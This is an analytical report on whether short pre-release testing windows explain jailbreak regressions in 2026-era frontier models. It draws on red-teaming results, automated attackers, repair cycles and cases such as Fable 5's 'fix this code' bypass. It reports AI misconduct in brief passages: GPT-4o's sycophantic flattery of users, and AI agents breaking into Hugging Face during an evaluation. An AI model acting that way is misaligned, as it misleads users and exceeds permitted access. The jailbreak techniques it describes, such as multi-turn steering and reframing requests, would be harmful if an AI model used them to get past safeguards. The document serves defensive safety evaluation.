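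The number of people attacking a model after launch is a much poorer explanation for a jailbreak regression. The public attacked the previous model too, usually for longer. When researchers run the same attacks on both models, the number of people who attacked either one doesn't directly affect the success rates.

Users can still bias that comparison through their choice of attacks. Suppose they spend a week attacking a new model and post the ten prompts that work best. Some of these prompts fail on the old model because nobody adjusted them for it, so the new model looks worse even if both are equally robust. Prompts developed against the old model have the opposite bias, especially if the company has since trained the new model to refuse them. A fair comparison needs attacks that predate both models, or an equally thorough search for attacks on each.

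Developers can also have many outsiders look for jailbreaks before release. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its public challenge and $95,000 over the private programme, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. With enough people, a week can include thousands of hours of testing. This works best for filters, which a company can put around an older model, because opening an unreleased model to everyone would amount to releasing it.

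### Automated attackers

Automation makes the length of a testing period an even weaker guide to how much testing was done, because a developer can run a thousand copies of an attacking program at once. A search that would take one copy 1,000 hours then takes an hour, as long as the copies don't all try the same things. Testing is then limited by the budget and the quality of the attacking program.

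FAR.AI measures such searches in dollars. Its toolkit breaks known jailbreaks into basic parts and recombines them automatically. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost of finding one was:

- **Grok 4.5:** $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain, and $24 for hacking alone.
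- **Gemini 3.1 Pro:** under $300.
- **Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol:** none found, and an estimated cost of more than $14,000 if one exists.

The formula works for money as well as hours. If a jailbreak costs $300 to find on average, a developer that spends $1,000 on the same search has a less than 4% chance of missing it. If the average cost is $58, that chance is close to zero. Some parts of the successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI thinks a person could find them in about 15 minutes. A rushed schedule is therefore a weak excuse for missing these flaws, although the developers would have needed a comparable toolkit ready before testing began.

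Finding no jailbreaks in such a search is less informative than it looks, because skilled people and automated tools together can find jailbreaks that neither finds alone. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and for some models an expert who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Similarly, participants in Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version of the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and a lot of work.

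Automated searches can also succeed without anyone noticing. When FAR.AI checked its grader against human reviewers, the grader missed 21 of the 85 Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that the reviewers judged harmful. A search that overlooks a quarter of its successes at random takes about a third longer, on average, to register the first one.

The gap between human and automated attackers can be large. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of that name, which OpenAI trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. If all the scenarios were equally hard and the simple model held, the humans would have needed about 13 times as much effort to match GPT-Red. Some scenarios were probably much harder than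 others, so the true figure is likely higher.

These attacks were prompt injections, so the numbers don't carry over directly to jailbreaks. They do show that the length of a testing window is a poor measure of how much a developer can learn in it. A developer with an attacker like GPT-Red could learn more in a week than a human team in two months. But OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as in some of its largest post-training runs. Developers have to train such an attacker well before the window opens, and a company without one can't make up for that in the last week.

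Automated searches can also continue after launch. OpenAI planned to run its automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 continuously while the models were in use.

### Attacks invented after launch

Some jailbreaks use techniques that nobody knew about during testing. In 2026, UK AISI announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that human attackers had broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of attempts. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already released.

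A new technique can suddenly cut the time needed to find a flaw from 100,000 hours to 10. The simple model doesn't account for this because it treats a flaw's difficulty as fixed. Another month of testing before the technique existed would have helped only if the testers had invented it themselves.

Testers sometimes discover new attacks themselves. The UK institute's experts developed one within the 7 hours they spent on the later of their two systems, so a longer test might still have found a jailbreak that nobody knew at launch. That is less likely when the discovery depended on something that didn't exist yet, such as a more capable attacking model. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated, because in two years of testing his team has found better methods each time the defenders improved.

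A new technique is also a poor explanation for a regression, since attackers can use it on old and new models alike. Newer models often resist it better, because developers can train them against attacks they have learned about. The prompt injection that nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

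## When testers find a jailbreak before launch, is it fixed?

Developers usually try to fix the jailbreaks that testers report, but a fix may stop only the reported attack and leave similar ones working. Developers also release models with weaknesses that they have measured and decided to accept. More time before launch can help developers finish a repair, but it doesn't help with weaknesses they have chosen not to fix. Most of the detailed accounts are OpenAI's descriptions of its own work.

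### From report to repair

The developer must first reproduce the attack. A model's answers vary between attempts, so engineers must run the tester's prompt many times and check that the answers would help an attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers submit full records of their attacks for this purpose. OpenAI then measures how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks and whether it makes the model worse at the task. A jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write working code is less urgent to fix.

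Engineers then work out which layer of protection failed and choose a repair. They can often change a filter's rules or cut-off quickly. Training the filter on examples of the attack takes longer, and retraining the model takes longer still, because the result is a new version that needs testing again. Some filters read a model's internal activations. OpenAI has to train these separately for each model, so it can't finish them on an older model.

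The next step is to check whether the fix newly blocks harmless requests, since a filter broad enough to stop the attack may block them too. SecureBio found this kind of trade-off when it tested OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

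Finally, testers retry the attack and variations on it. The people who found the attack are well placed to do this because they know how they would adapt it.

Developers can make narrow repairs very quickly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found a way to bypass ChatGPT Agent's protections, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. That attack relied partly on ordinary software vulnerabilities, which engineers can often patch without retraining a model.

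A short testing window mainly reduces the time for retraining and the final retest. Suppose testers have one working week and report a jailbreak on Tuesday. If engineers change the filter by Thursday, the testers have Friday to attack the new version. If they break it again, the company has to delay the launch or release a model with a known jailbreak. A month would allow several rounds of fixing and retesting.

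### GPT-5.5: a repair the institute couldn't check

The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking in GPT-5.5. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. But the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem, as OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card of April 23, 2026.

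The updates may have blocked the whole attack, only its exact wording, or neither. Other outside red-teamers had found hacking jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious ones the company had verified. That is some evidence that OpenAI could repair such flaws, but those were different attacks, so it doesn't show whether the institute's jailbreak still worked.

OpenAI's biology tests show that a fix may leave the model itself unchanged. Expert red-teamers got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden answers after sustained effort, but a filter recognised the most serious jailbreaks. OpenAI counted those jailbreaks as blocked because the launch version stopped them. An attacker who later got past the filter might find the same weakness in the model.

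A few more days before launch could plausibly have helped with the institute's jailbreak. Engineers can usually correct a configuration error much faster than they can retrain a model, and the institute already had an attack to rerun. But OpenAI doesn't say when anyone noticed the error or whether the launch date prevented another test. If the institute discovered the error only after release, a slightly later launch might have made no difference.

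### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

The UK institute and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repair on GPT-5.6. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, according to OpenAI's system card, and often developed them within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model searched for software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its hacking ability.

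By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were or how long the search took in each. If later searches took much longer, that would be good evidence that the repairs were strengthening the whole system.

As in earlier tests, the institute had much better access than a real attacker. It could read the exact wording of the rules the filters enforced and the reasoning of the AI system that applied them. It also saw immediately how the filters had classified each message, so it could tell what had triggered a block and change only that part. The public would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI later failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which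 is consistent with this.

OpenAI had more complete success with flaws that other testers found. It says that it dealt with every finding from the four private red-teaming organisations before launch. It also gives figures for the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search, which it tried on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
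| Jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards before repair | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards after repair | 0% |

The jailbreak barely affected the model's ability, so the fall from 83.0% to 10.0% came from the safeguards blocking the jailbreak. The repair then stopped the attempts that still succeeded. The result covers only this attack, and the institute's experience suggests that others remained.

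OpenAI wrote in an earlier version of the card that it also tested the safeguards during a preview period, before making GPT-5.6 broadly available. A preview gives a developer more time for repairs while fewer people have access. Even with the preview and more than a month of private red-teaming, OpenAI launched the model knowing that the institute expected to find more jailbreaks.

This was partly a decision about what counts as safe enough. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model and aims to make them hard to find, so finding another one doesn't necessarily delay a launch.

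### Why repairing one jailbreak leaves others

Suppose a system has 50 similar but separate flaws, and a tester needs an average of 300 hours to find any particular one. Under the simple search model, the tester finds the first flaw in about 6 hours, because any of the 50 will do. If the company fixes each flaw separately, progress is slow at first:

| Flaws repaired | Flaws left | Average time to find the next one |
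|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6 hours |
| 1 | 49 | 6.1 hours |
| 10 | 40 | 7.5 hours |
| 25 | 25 | 12 hours |
| 45 | 5 | 60 hours |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can fix every jailbreak testers report and testers can still find a new one within hours in the next round. Real testers also learn between rounds, which could hide some of the developer's progress.

A fix is much more useful if it removes a weakness that many jailbreaks exploit. Suppose a filter checks each message separately, so attackers can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Training the filter on one such conversation may block only that conversation and close copies of it. Having the filter process the whole conversation could block most attacks of this kind, but it requires a larger change to the system and more testing for side effects.

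Developers can check whether a fix also blocks similar attacks by testing variations of the original. OpenAI did this systematically for GPT-6 Astra, and none of the variations produced a working exploit on its benchmark. OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, then added protections against those too. So the fixes seem to have blocked more than the exact attacks testers had reported, but other kinds of attack remained.

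A developer that lacks time for a precise repair can block a wider range of requests and loosen the restrictions later, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI let users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise predicted that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would cause more inconvenience at launch than the company ultimately wanted. A short schedule can therefore lead to over-refusal instead of an unrepaired jailbreak if the developer is cautious.

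### Regressions that OpenAI disclosed at release

A developer that publishes a worse safety score on launch day found the weakness before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored worse than its direct predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on a jailbreak test in which attackers can probe the model, adapt to its answers and escalate over several messages. OpenAI released the model anyway and called the result "directional rather than definitive".

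Some caution is warranted because the test measures how often a model resists every attack in a series, so small differences add up. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, a model resists all 100 attacks about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 1.5% per attack, that falls to 22%. An automated judge that wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of answers would produce the same drop without any change in the model.

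A developer can often find out whether a regression is real by running more attempts and having people read the flagged answers. OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content, which had fallen from 94.3% to 86.8%, and found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. Checks like this take time, so a rushed developer may release a model before finishing them. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said it was still improving both the jailbreak test and its models' resistance.

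OpenAI has also published lower scores on requests that are mostly not jailbreaks:

| New model and predecessor | Type of request | Predecessor: answers within the rules | New model: answers within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, after GPT-5.4 Thinking | Hacking, from real use | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, after GPT-5.3 Instant | Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, after GPT-5.3 Instant | Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% |
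| GPT-5.6 Sol, after GPT-5.5 | Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% |

OpenAI chose these requests because they were difficult, so the scores greatly overstate how often ordinary users would see a forbidden answer. It ran the gore and sexual-content tests without the model's surrounding safeguards. OpenAI used an extra safeguard for GPT-5.5 Instant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. It also restricted gore and sexual content further for users it believed to be under 18.

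OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing these models don't mention a lack of time, though it might have retrained them if it had had another month. For example, when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's use in ChatGPT, it predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. It judged that the absolute rate was still low and that the model met its safety standard. Google also knew before the general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash that the model broke its content rules more often than its predecessor did.

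Developers fix some weaknesses in the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of OpenAI's severe biology prompts, slightly more than GPT-5.5. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which gave unsafe answers to 0.2%. Astra also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. This doesn't show that OpenAI could have fixed GPT-5.6 Sol in eight weeks, because Astra is a different model trained with new methods. But a developer that expects to release a better model soon has less reason to delay the current one.

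### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

After updating GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI gave an unusually candid account of overruling its testers. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

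OpenAI's update did well in automated tests before launch, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these concerns, but launched it because the users had reacted well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

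Users could see the behaviour without getting around a refusal, so this was not a jailbreak. It is still relevant to whether a developer would act on a jailbreak that testers found, because the company faced a similar decision. Testers had raised a concern they couldn't measure, other results looked good, and the update was otherwise ready to launch.

More time might have helped OpenAI turn the testers' impression into a measurement. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems. But OpenAI says it gave too much weight to the users' reactions and too little to the testers' concerns, and it doesn't blame the schedule.

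A confirmed jailbreak would probably have been harder to overrule, because a tester can show managers the dangerous answer and OpenAI's tests for misuse by malicious users could already block a launch. A vaguer warning, such as a tester's feeling that a plausible story more easily gets the model to comply, is closer to the GPT-4o case. Anthropic's reviewers noticed something like this in Claude Fable 5.1, and the company released the model.

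OpenAI fixed the problem with the GPT-4o update quickly once it decided to act. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also changed its process so that behaviour problems can block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative.

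A developer can restore an old version like this only if it controls the copies people use. It can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so fixing jailbreaks before launch matters more for models whose weights are released publicly.

### Old jailbreaks that still work

A fix can also fail to carry over to the next model, because new training can change how a model responds to an old attack. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

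OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra for such failures by replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the model with its safeguards active. It found no material regressions. None of the hacking jailbreaks that testers had previously reported led to a successful exploit on its benchmark.

As in the Wren example, replaying stored prompts takes little time because nobody has to invent an attack. Running 10,000 prompts ten times each, at a minute per attempt, takes under three and a half hours if the company runs 500 attempts at once. Long hacking tasks take longer, and people may need to check some of the results, but the company can prepare the prompts and scoring rules months before the new model is ready.

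A replay can give false reassurance if the developer has trained the model on the same prompts. The model may have learned to refuse those prompts while remaining vulnerable to slightly different ones. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in a separate test of GPT-6 Astra without its filters. It used a fixed set of jailbreaks that AI attackers had written against earlier models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. These are the results for high-risk biology requests:

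| Model | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% |

The prompts were designed to work on older models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's very low score is weak evidence of its general resistance. The results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, are more useful. About 14% of these jailbreaks still worked on GPT-6 Sol and about 26% on GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI knew this and released both models with additional safeguards around them. Regression testing can show that an old attack still works, but the developer must then decide whether to fix it.

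### Lack of time or a decision to release

With another month before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI could have given the UK institute a correctly configured version and repaired anything that still failed. Of these cases, this is the most likely to reflect a lack of time for repairs, although OpenAI doesn't say that the schedule was the reason. For the GPT-4o update and the disclosed regressions, the stated reasons suggest a decision to release rather than a lack of time.

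GPT-5.6 is a mixed case. The institute found jailbreaks within hours, so it did not lack the time to find them. Another month of fixing them one by one might have changed little, but a month spent on a broader repair could have helped more. OpenAI also chose to release the model while the institute still expected to find more jailbreaks.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is harder to classify. If DeepSeek never tried the old jailbreak on the new model, its testing was too narrow. If it did, the company either ran out of time to fix the flaw or chose to release the model anyway.

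None of these cases clearly involves a lack of time to find the flaw, partly because developers can report only the flaws they know about. Lack of time remains a plausible reason for missing flaws that are hard to find, like those in Anthropic's filters.

It is also hard to distinguish too little time from a decision to release, because developers set their own launch dates. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It had concluded that the model might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which requires stronger protection. A company that can delay one launch for repairs could delay others, unless pressure from competitors or customers is too great.

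## Do models that were tested longer hold up better after release?

Two of the most heavily tested models of 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have resisted outside attacks better than most. But their developers also built unusually strong safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from testing. Heavy testing also did not prevent surprises after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after thousands of hours of safeguard testing, and withdrew it three days later.

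### Fable 5 before launch

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that in the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. It doesn't give an exact total or say how long each group had.

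Participants in a bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. Another outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

The bounty result of 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak was compatible with someone finding one on launch day. Under the simple search model, the result rules out (with 95% confidence) only an average search time below about 330 hours. If the public spends 1,000 hours a day on attacks, it would find a flaw that takes 330 hours to find on average in about eight hours.

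The UK institute got further than the bounty hunters. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in "a brief initial testing window". So a model can receive thousands of hours of testing while the group most likely to break it gets little time. Since the institute had broken every system in its trends report, a longer window might well have produced a complete jailbreak before launch. Anthropic knew about the institute's progress when it released the model, and its stated goal was to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

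### Two public jailbreaks in three days

Shortly after the launch, an anonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots in which the model appeared to give useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny said the attack used several AI agents to write the prompts.

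An Anthropic spokesperson replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The company said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, which is plausible because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, and that the rest contained only general information already public. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but this doesn't disable the separate filters that Anthropic relies on for the most dangerous requests.

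Much of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Getting a model to answer after it has refused normally counts, at least as a jailbreak of the innermost layer of protection. Anthropic used the term only for attacks that also defeat the filters and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Pliny's screenshots are evidence that refusals could fail, but not that the whole system did.

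The second jailbreak had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 software with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that when they then asked it to "fix this code", it wrote the patches. The researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses in someone else's software.

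Kahn's account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

### The order of June 12

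Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone, and on June 12 the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

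Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said no leading developer could release a new model under that standard. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could also find flaws in code, and that defenders were losing a useful tool. They described Fable 5's protections as so aggressive that security experts had joked about them on launch day.

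The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had worsened relations because the administration saw her as a political opponent. A passage Willison quoted suggests that getting the model back might depend partly on "an attitude fix". If so, the withdrawal is a poor measure of how weak the safeguards were.

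A less political criticism of Anthropic is that thousands of hours of testing left a three-word bypass in place. This is a fair criticism of the testing's coverage, but it doesn't support the rushed-testing explanation, because typing "fix this code" takes seconds and any testing window was long enough to try it. Either nobody tried it on vulnerable code, or someone did and Anthropic considered the answer acceptable.

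The second possibility fits the list of permitted uses that Anthropic published after the model returned. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities counts as benign, and the filters aren't meant to block it. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find counts as low-risk, but the filters still block many such requests as a safety margin. Anthropic accepted that Amazon had got past the safeguards, but only for low-risk requests of this kind.

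Moussouris wrote that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also stops more harmless coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Delaying the June 9 launch by a few weeks might have given Anthropic time to train this filter before release, but only if it had already regarded the behaviour as a problem.

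### Has anyone found a universal jailbreak since?

Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 on June 30, and none appears to have become public since. FAR.AI's automated search also failed to find one. The lack of a known universal jailbreak after several months of public attacks is better evidence than the bounty, though Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks of that time. Someone may also have found one and kept it secret, or reported it privately through the programme Anthropic opened in July for hacking-related jailbreaks.

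Narrower jailbreaks do exist. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall attributes the withdrawal to Pliny's jailbreak, but Anthropic and Kahn both trace it to Amazon's report.

In December 2026 a security researcher accused Anthropic of failing to fix an older jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had described seven techniques in July, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved. He tried one again a few days before the company went public in November, and says exactly the same prompts still worked.

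If he is right, Anthropic's repair failed or didn't last. By then the company had released a successor to Fable 5, so the result may not concern Fable 5. It also doesn't show that the technique gets past the filters on advanced hacking or biology.

### Surprises without a regression

Fable 5 had more dramatic surprises after launch than most models, yet it was harder to jailbreak than the models before it. Three comparisons agree on this:

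| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacks on simple hacking tasks | 56.6% succeeded | 5.4% succeeded |
| 0DIN's catalogue of known jailbreaks | 91 worked | 11 worked |
| Franco's fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 80 of 46,956 worked | 17 of 46,956 worked |

Each comparison has a weakness. Anthropic gave its automated attacker 400 turns and let it rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it, but some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Hall calls the figure of 11 a minimum because the withdrawal cut 0DIN's testing short. 0DIN's catalogue may also favour newer models, since researchers develop jailbreaks against whatever models are available at the time. In the third comparison, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used the same attacks, attacking model and judges for both targets,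 but fixed disguises hardly worked on either.

The three results have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Counting headlines would have put Fable 5 among the failures of 2026, even though running the same attacks on both models would have shown an improvement.

A measure of severity wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Scores are based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily attackers can find and use it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other factors, so Amazon's technique would probably score 0.

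This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but the score depends on what other tools can do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell would have been a serious problem in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. A new model could therefore have weaker safeguards than its predecessor and still receive better severity scores if its competitors had improved in the meantime.

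### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. The automated search took 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. No tester is known to have done that with Fable 5.

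Outsiders have had less success since the release. But FAR.AI's failed search was probably far smaller than OpenAI's, so it can't show that OpenAI fixed everything the institute might have found next.

The testing also didn't make the model itself clearly more resistant to jailbreaks. When OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding safeguards, the model resisted about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had instead improved those safeguards, adding filters that can stop a dangerous answer while the model is writing it.

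GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, improved much more in the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for this, not a longer search for flaws.

Some of Astra's delay had little to do with jailbreaks, so the length of the delay doesn't show how much extra time testers had to look for them. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks to secure its own systems after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. It also had to guard against the model taking harmful actions that no user had requested.

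OpenAI also reports that Astra is much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer tasks. Most of the evidence for Astra's improvement comes from OpenAI, and it is unclear how well the model has withstood outside attacks since its release.

### Grok 4 and the wider comparison

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which it published the following month. Within two days of the launch, the security company NeuralTrust reported a jailbreak that steered the model gradually over several messages. The jailbreak got Grok 4 to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail in about two thirds of attempts.

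Rushed testing would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. xAI may have run its tests without publishing a system card, and NeuralTrust's result doesn't show whether Grok 3 would have done any better. A year later, FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 also took very few resources to jailbreak. If xAI's models are weak release after release, one hurried launch wouldn't explain it, and the company probably invests little in safeguards generally.

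The table sets these models beside others. It gives an early outside finding for each, since nobody can be sure which was the first.

| Model and release | Reported window | Reported effort | Early outside finding | Regression? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests, about ten weeks for red-teaming | Over 100 outside red-teamers, hours unknown | Image attacks worked more often than on GPT-4V | Yes for images, no for most typed jailbreaks |
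| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Attacks succeeded 44% to 99% of the time | Unknown |
| o3, April 2025 | From under a week to 15 days | Unknown | An automated attack worked within ten tries | None in OpenAI's replay of old jailbreaks |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Jailbreak within two days | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | "Weeks", exact length unknown | Thousands of hours | 11 known jailbreaks worked on the first day | No |
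| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | A little over a month for private red-teamers | Over 700,000 GPU-hours, human hours unknown | No universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's search | Similar on jailbreaks, slightly worse on severe biology prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, in OpenAI's tests |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Unknown | At least 74 hours and 13,200 prompts from contractors | Persuasion worked about 18 times as often as on Fable 5 | Yes |

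The two clearest regressions, in GPT-4o's handling of images and in Fable 5.1, came after substantial red-teaming. The testers had concentrated on other areas, voice for GPT-4o and hacking for Fable 5.1. That counts against the idea that total testing effort protects a model from regressions, though two cases can't establish much.

### Why the table can't settle the cause

Half of these releases have no published testing window, so we can't rank all eight by testing time. Even with complete data, eight releases would be a very small sample. If three models had long tests and three had short ones, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three with long tests resisted attacks better than all three with short tests by luck alone.

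A larger problem is that testing and other safety work increase together. The UK AI Security Institute usually attributes differences in robustness to company effort and resources, of which testing is only one part, and to which systems get a company's best safeguards. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff and widened its filters in the same weeks that outsiders were attacking Fable 5, so Fable 5's later resistance could be due to any of these.

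Testing time also depends on the model. Developers have the most reason to test models with the most dangerous abilities, and they give those models the strictest filters. They may extend testing if a tester finds a serious flaw, so long testing can be a sign of a troubled model. This would make testing look less useful than it is.

Some models also attract more attackers than others. Hall expected tens of thousands of researchers to attack Fable 5 when it returned, and an obscure model would attract far fewer. Famous models can therefore have more known jailbreaks even if they are harder to break. Whether a model is open also matters. Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, a difference that a developer can't make up for with a few more weeks of testing.

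Looking at when testers found jailbreaks within a single testing period would be more informative. If they found serious ones in the first week and none in the next three, a fifth week would probably have added little. If they were still finding them in the last week, the developer stopped too early to have found them all. GPT-5.6 is closer to the second case because the institute succeeded in every round. Fable 5 may be too, because the institute was making progress when its testing period ended. Developers could publish the date of each serious finding without revealing how the attack worked.

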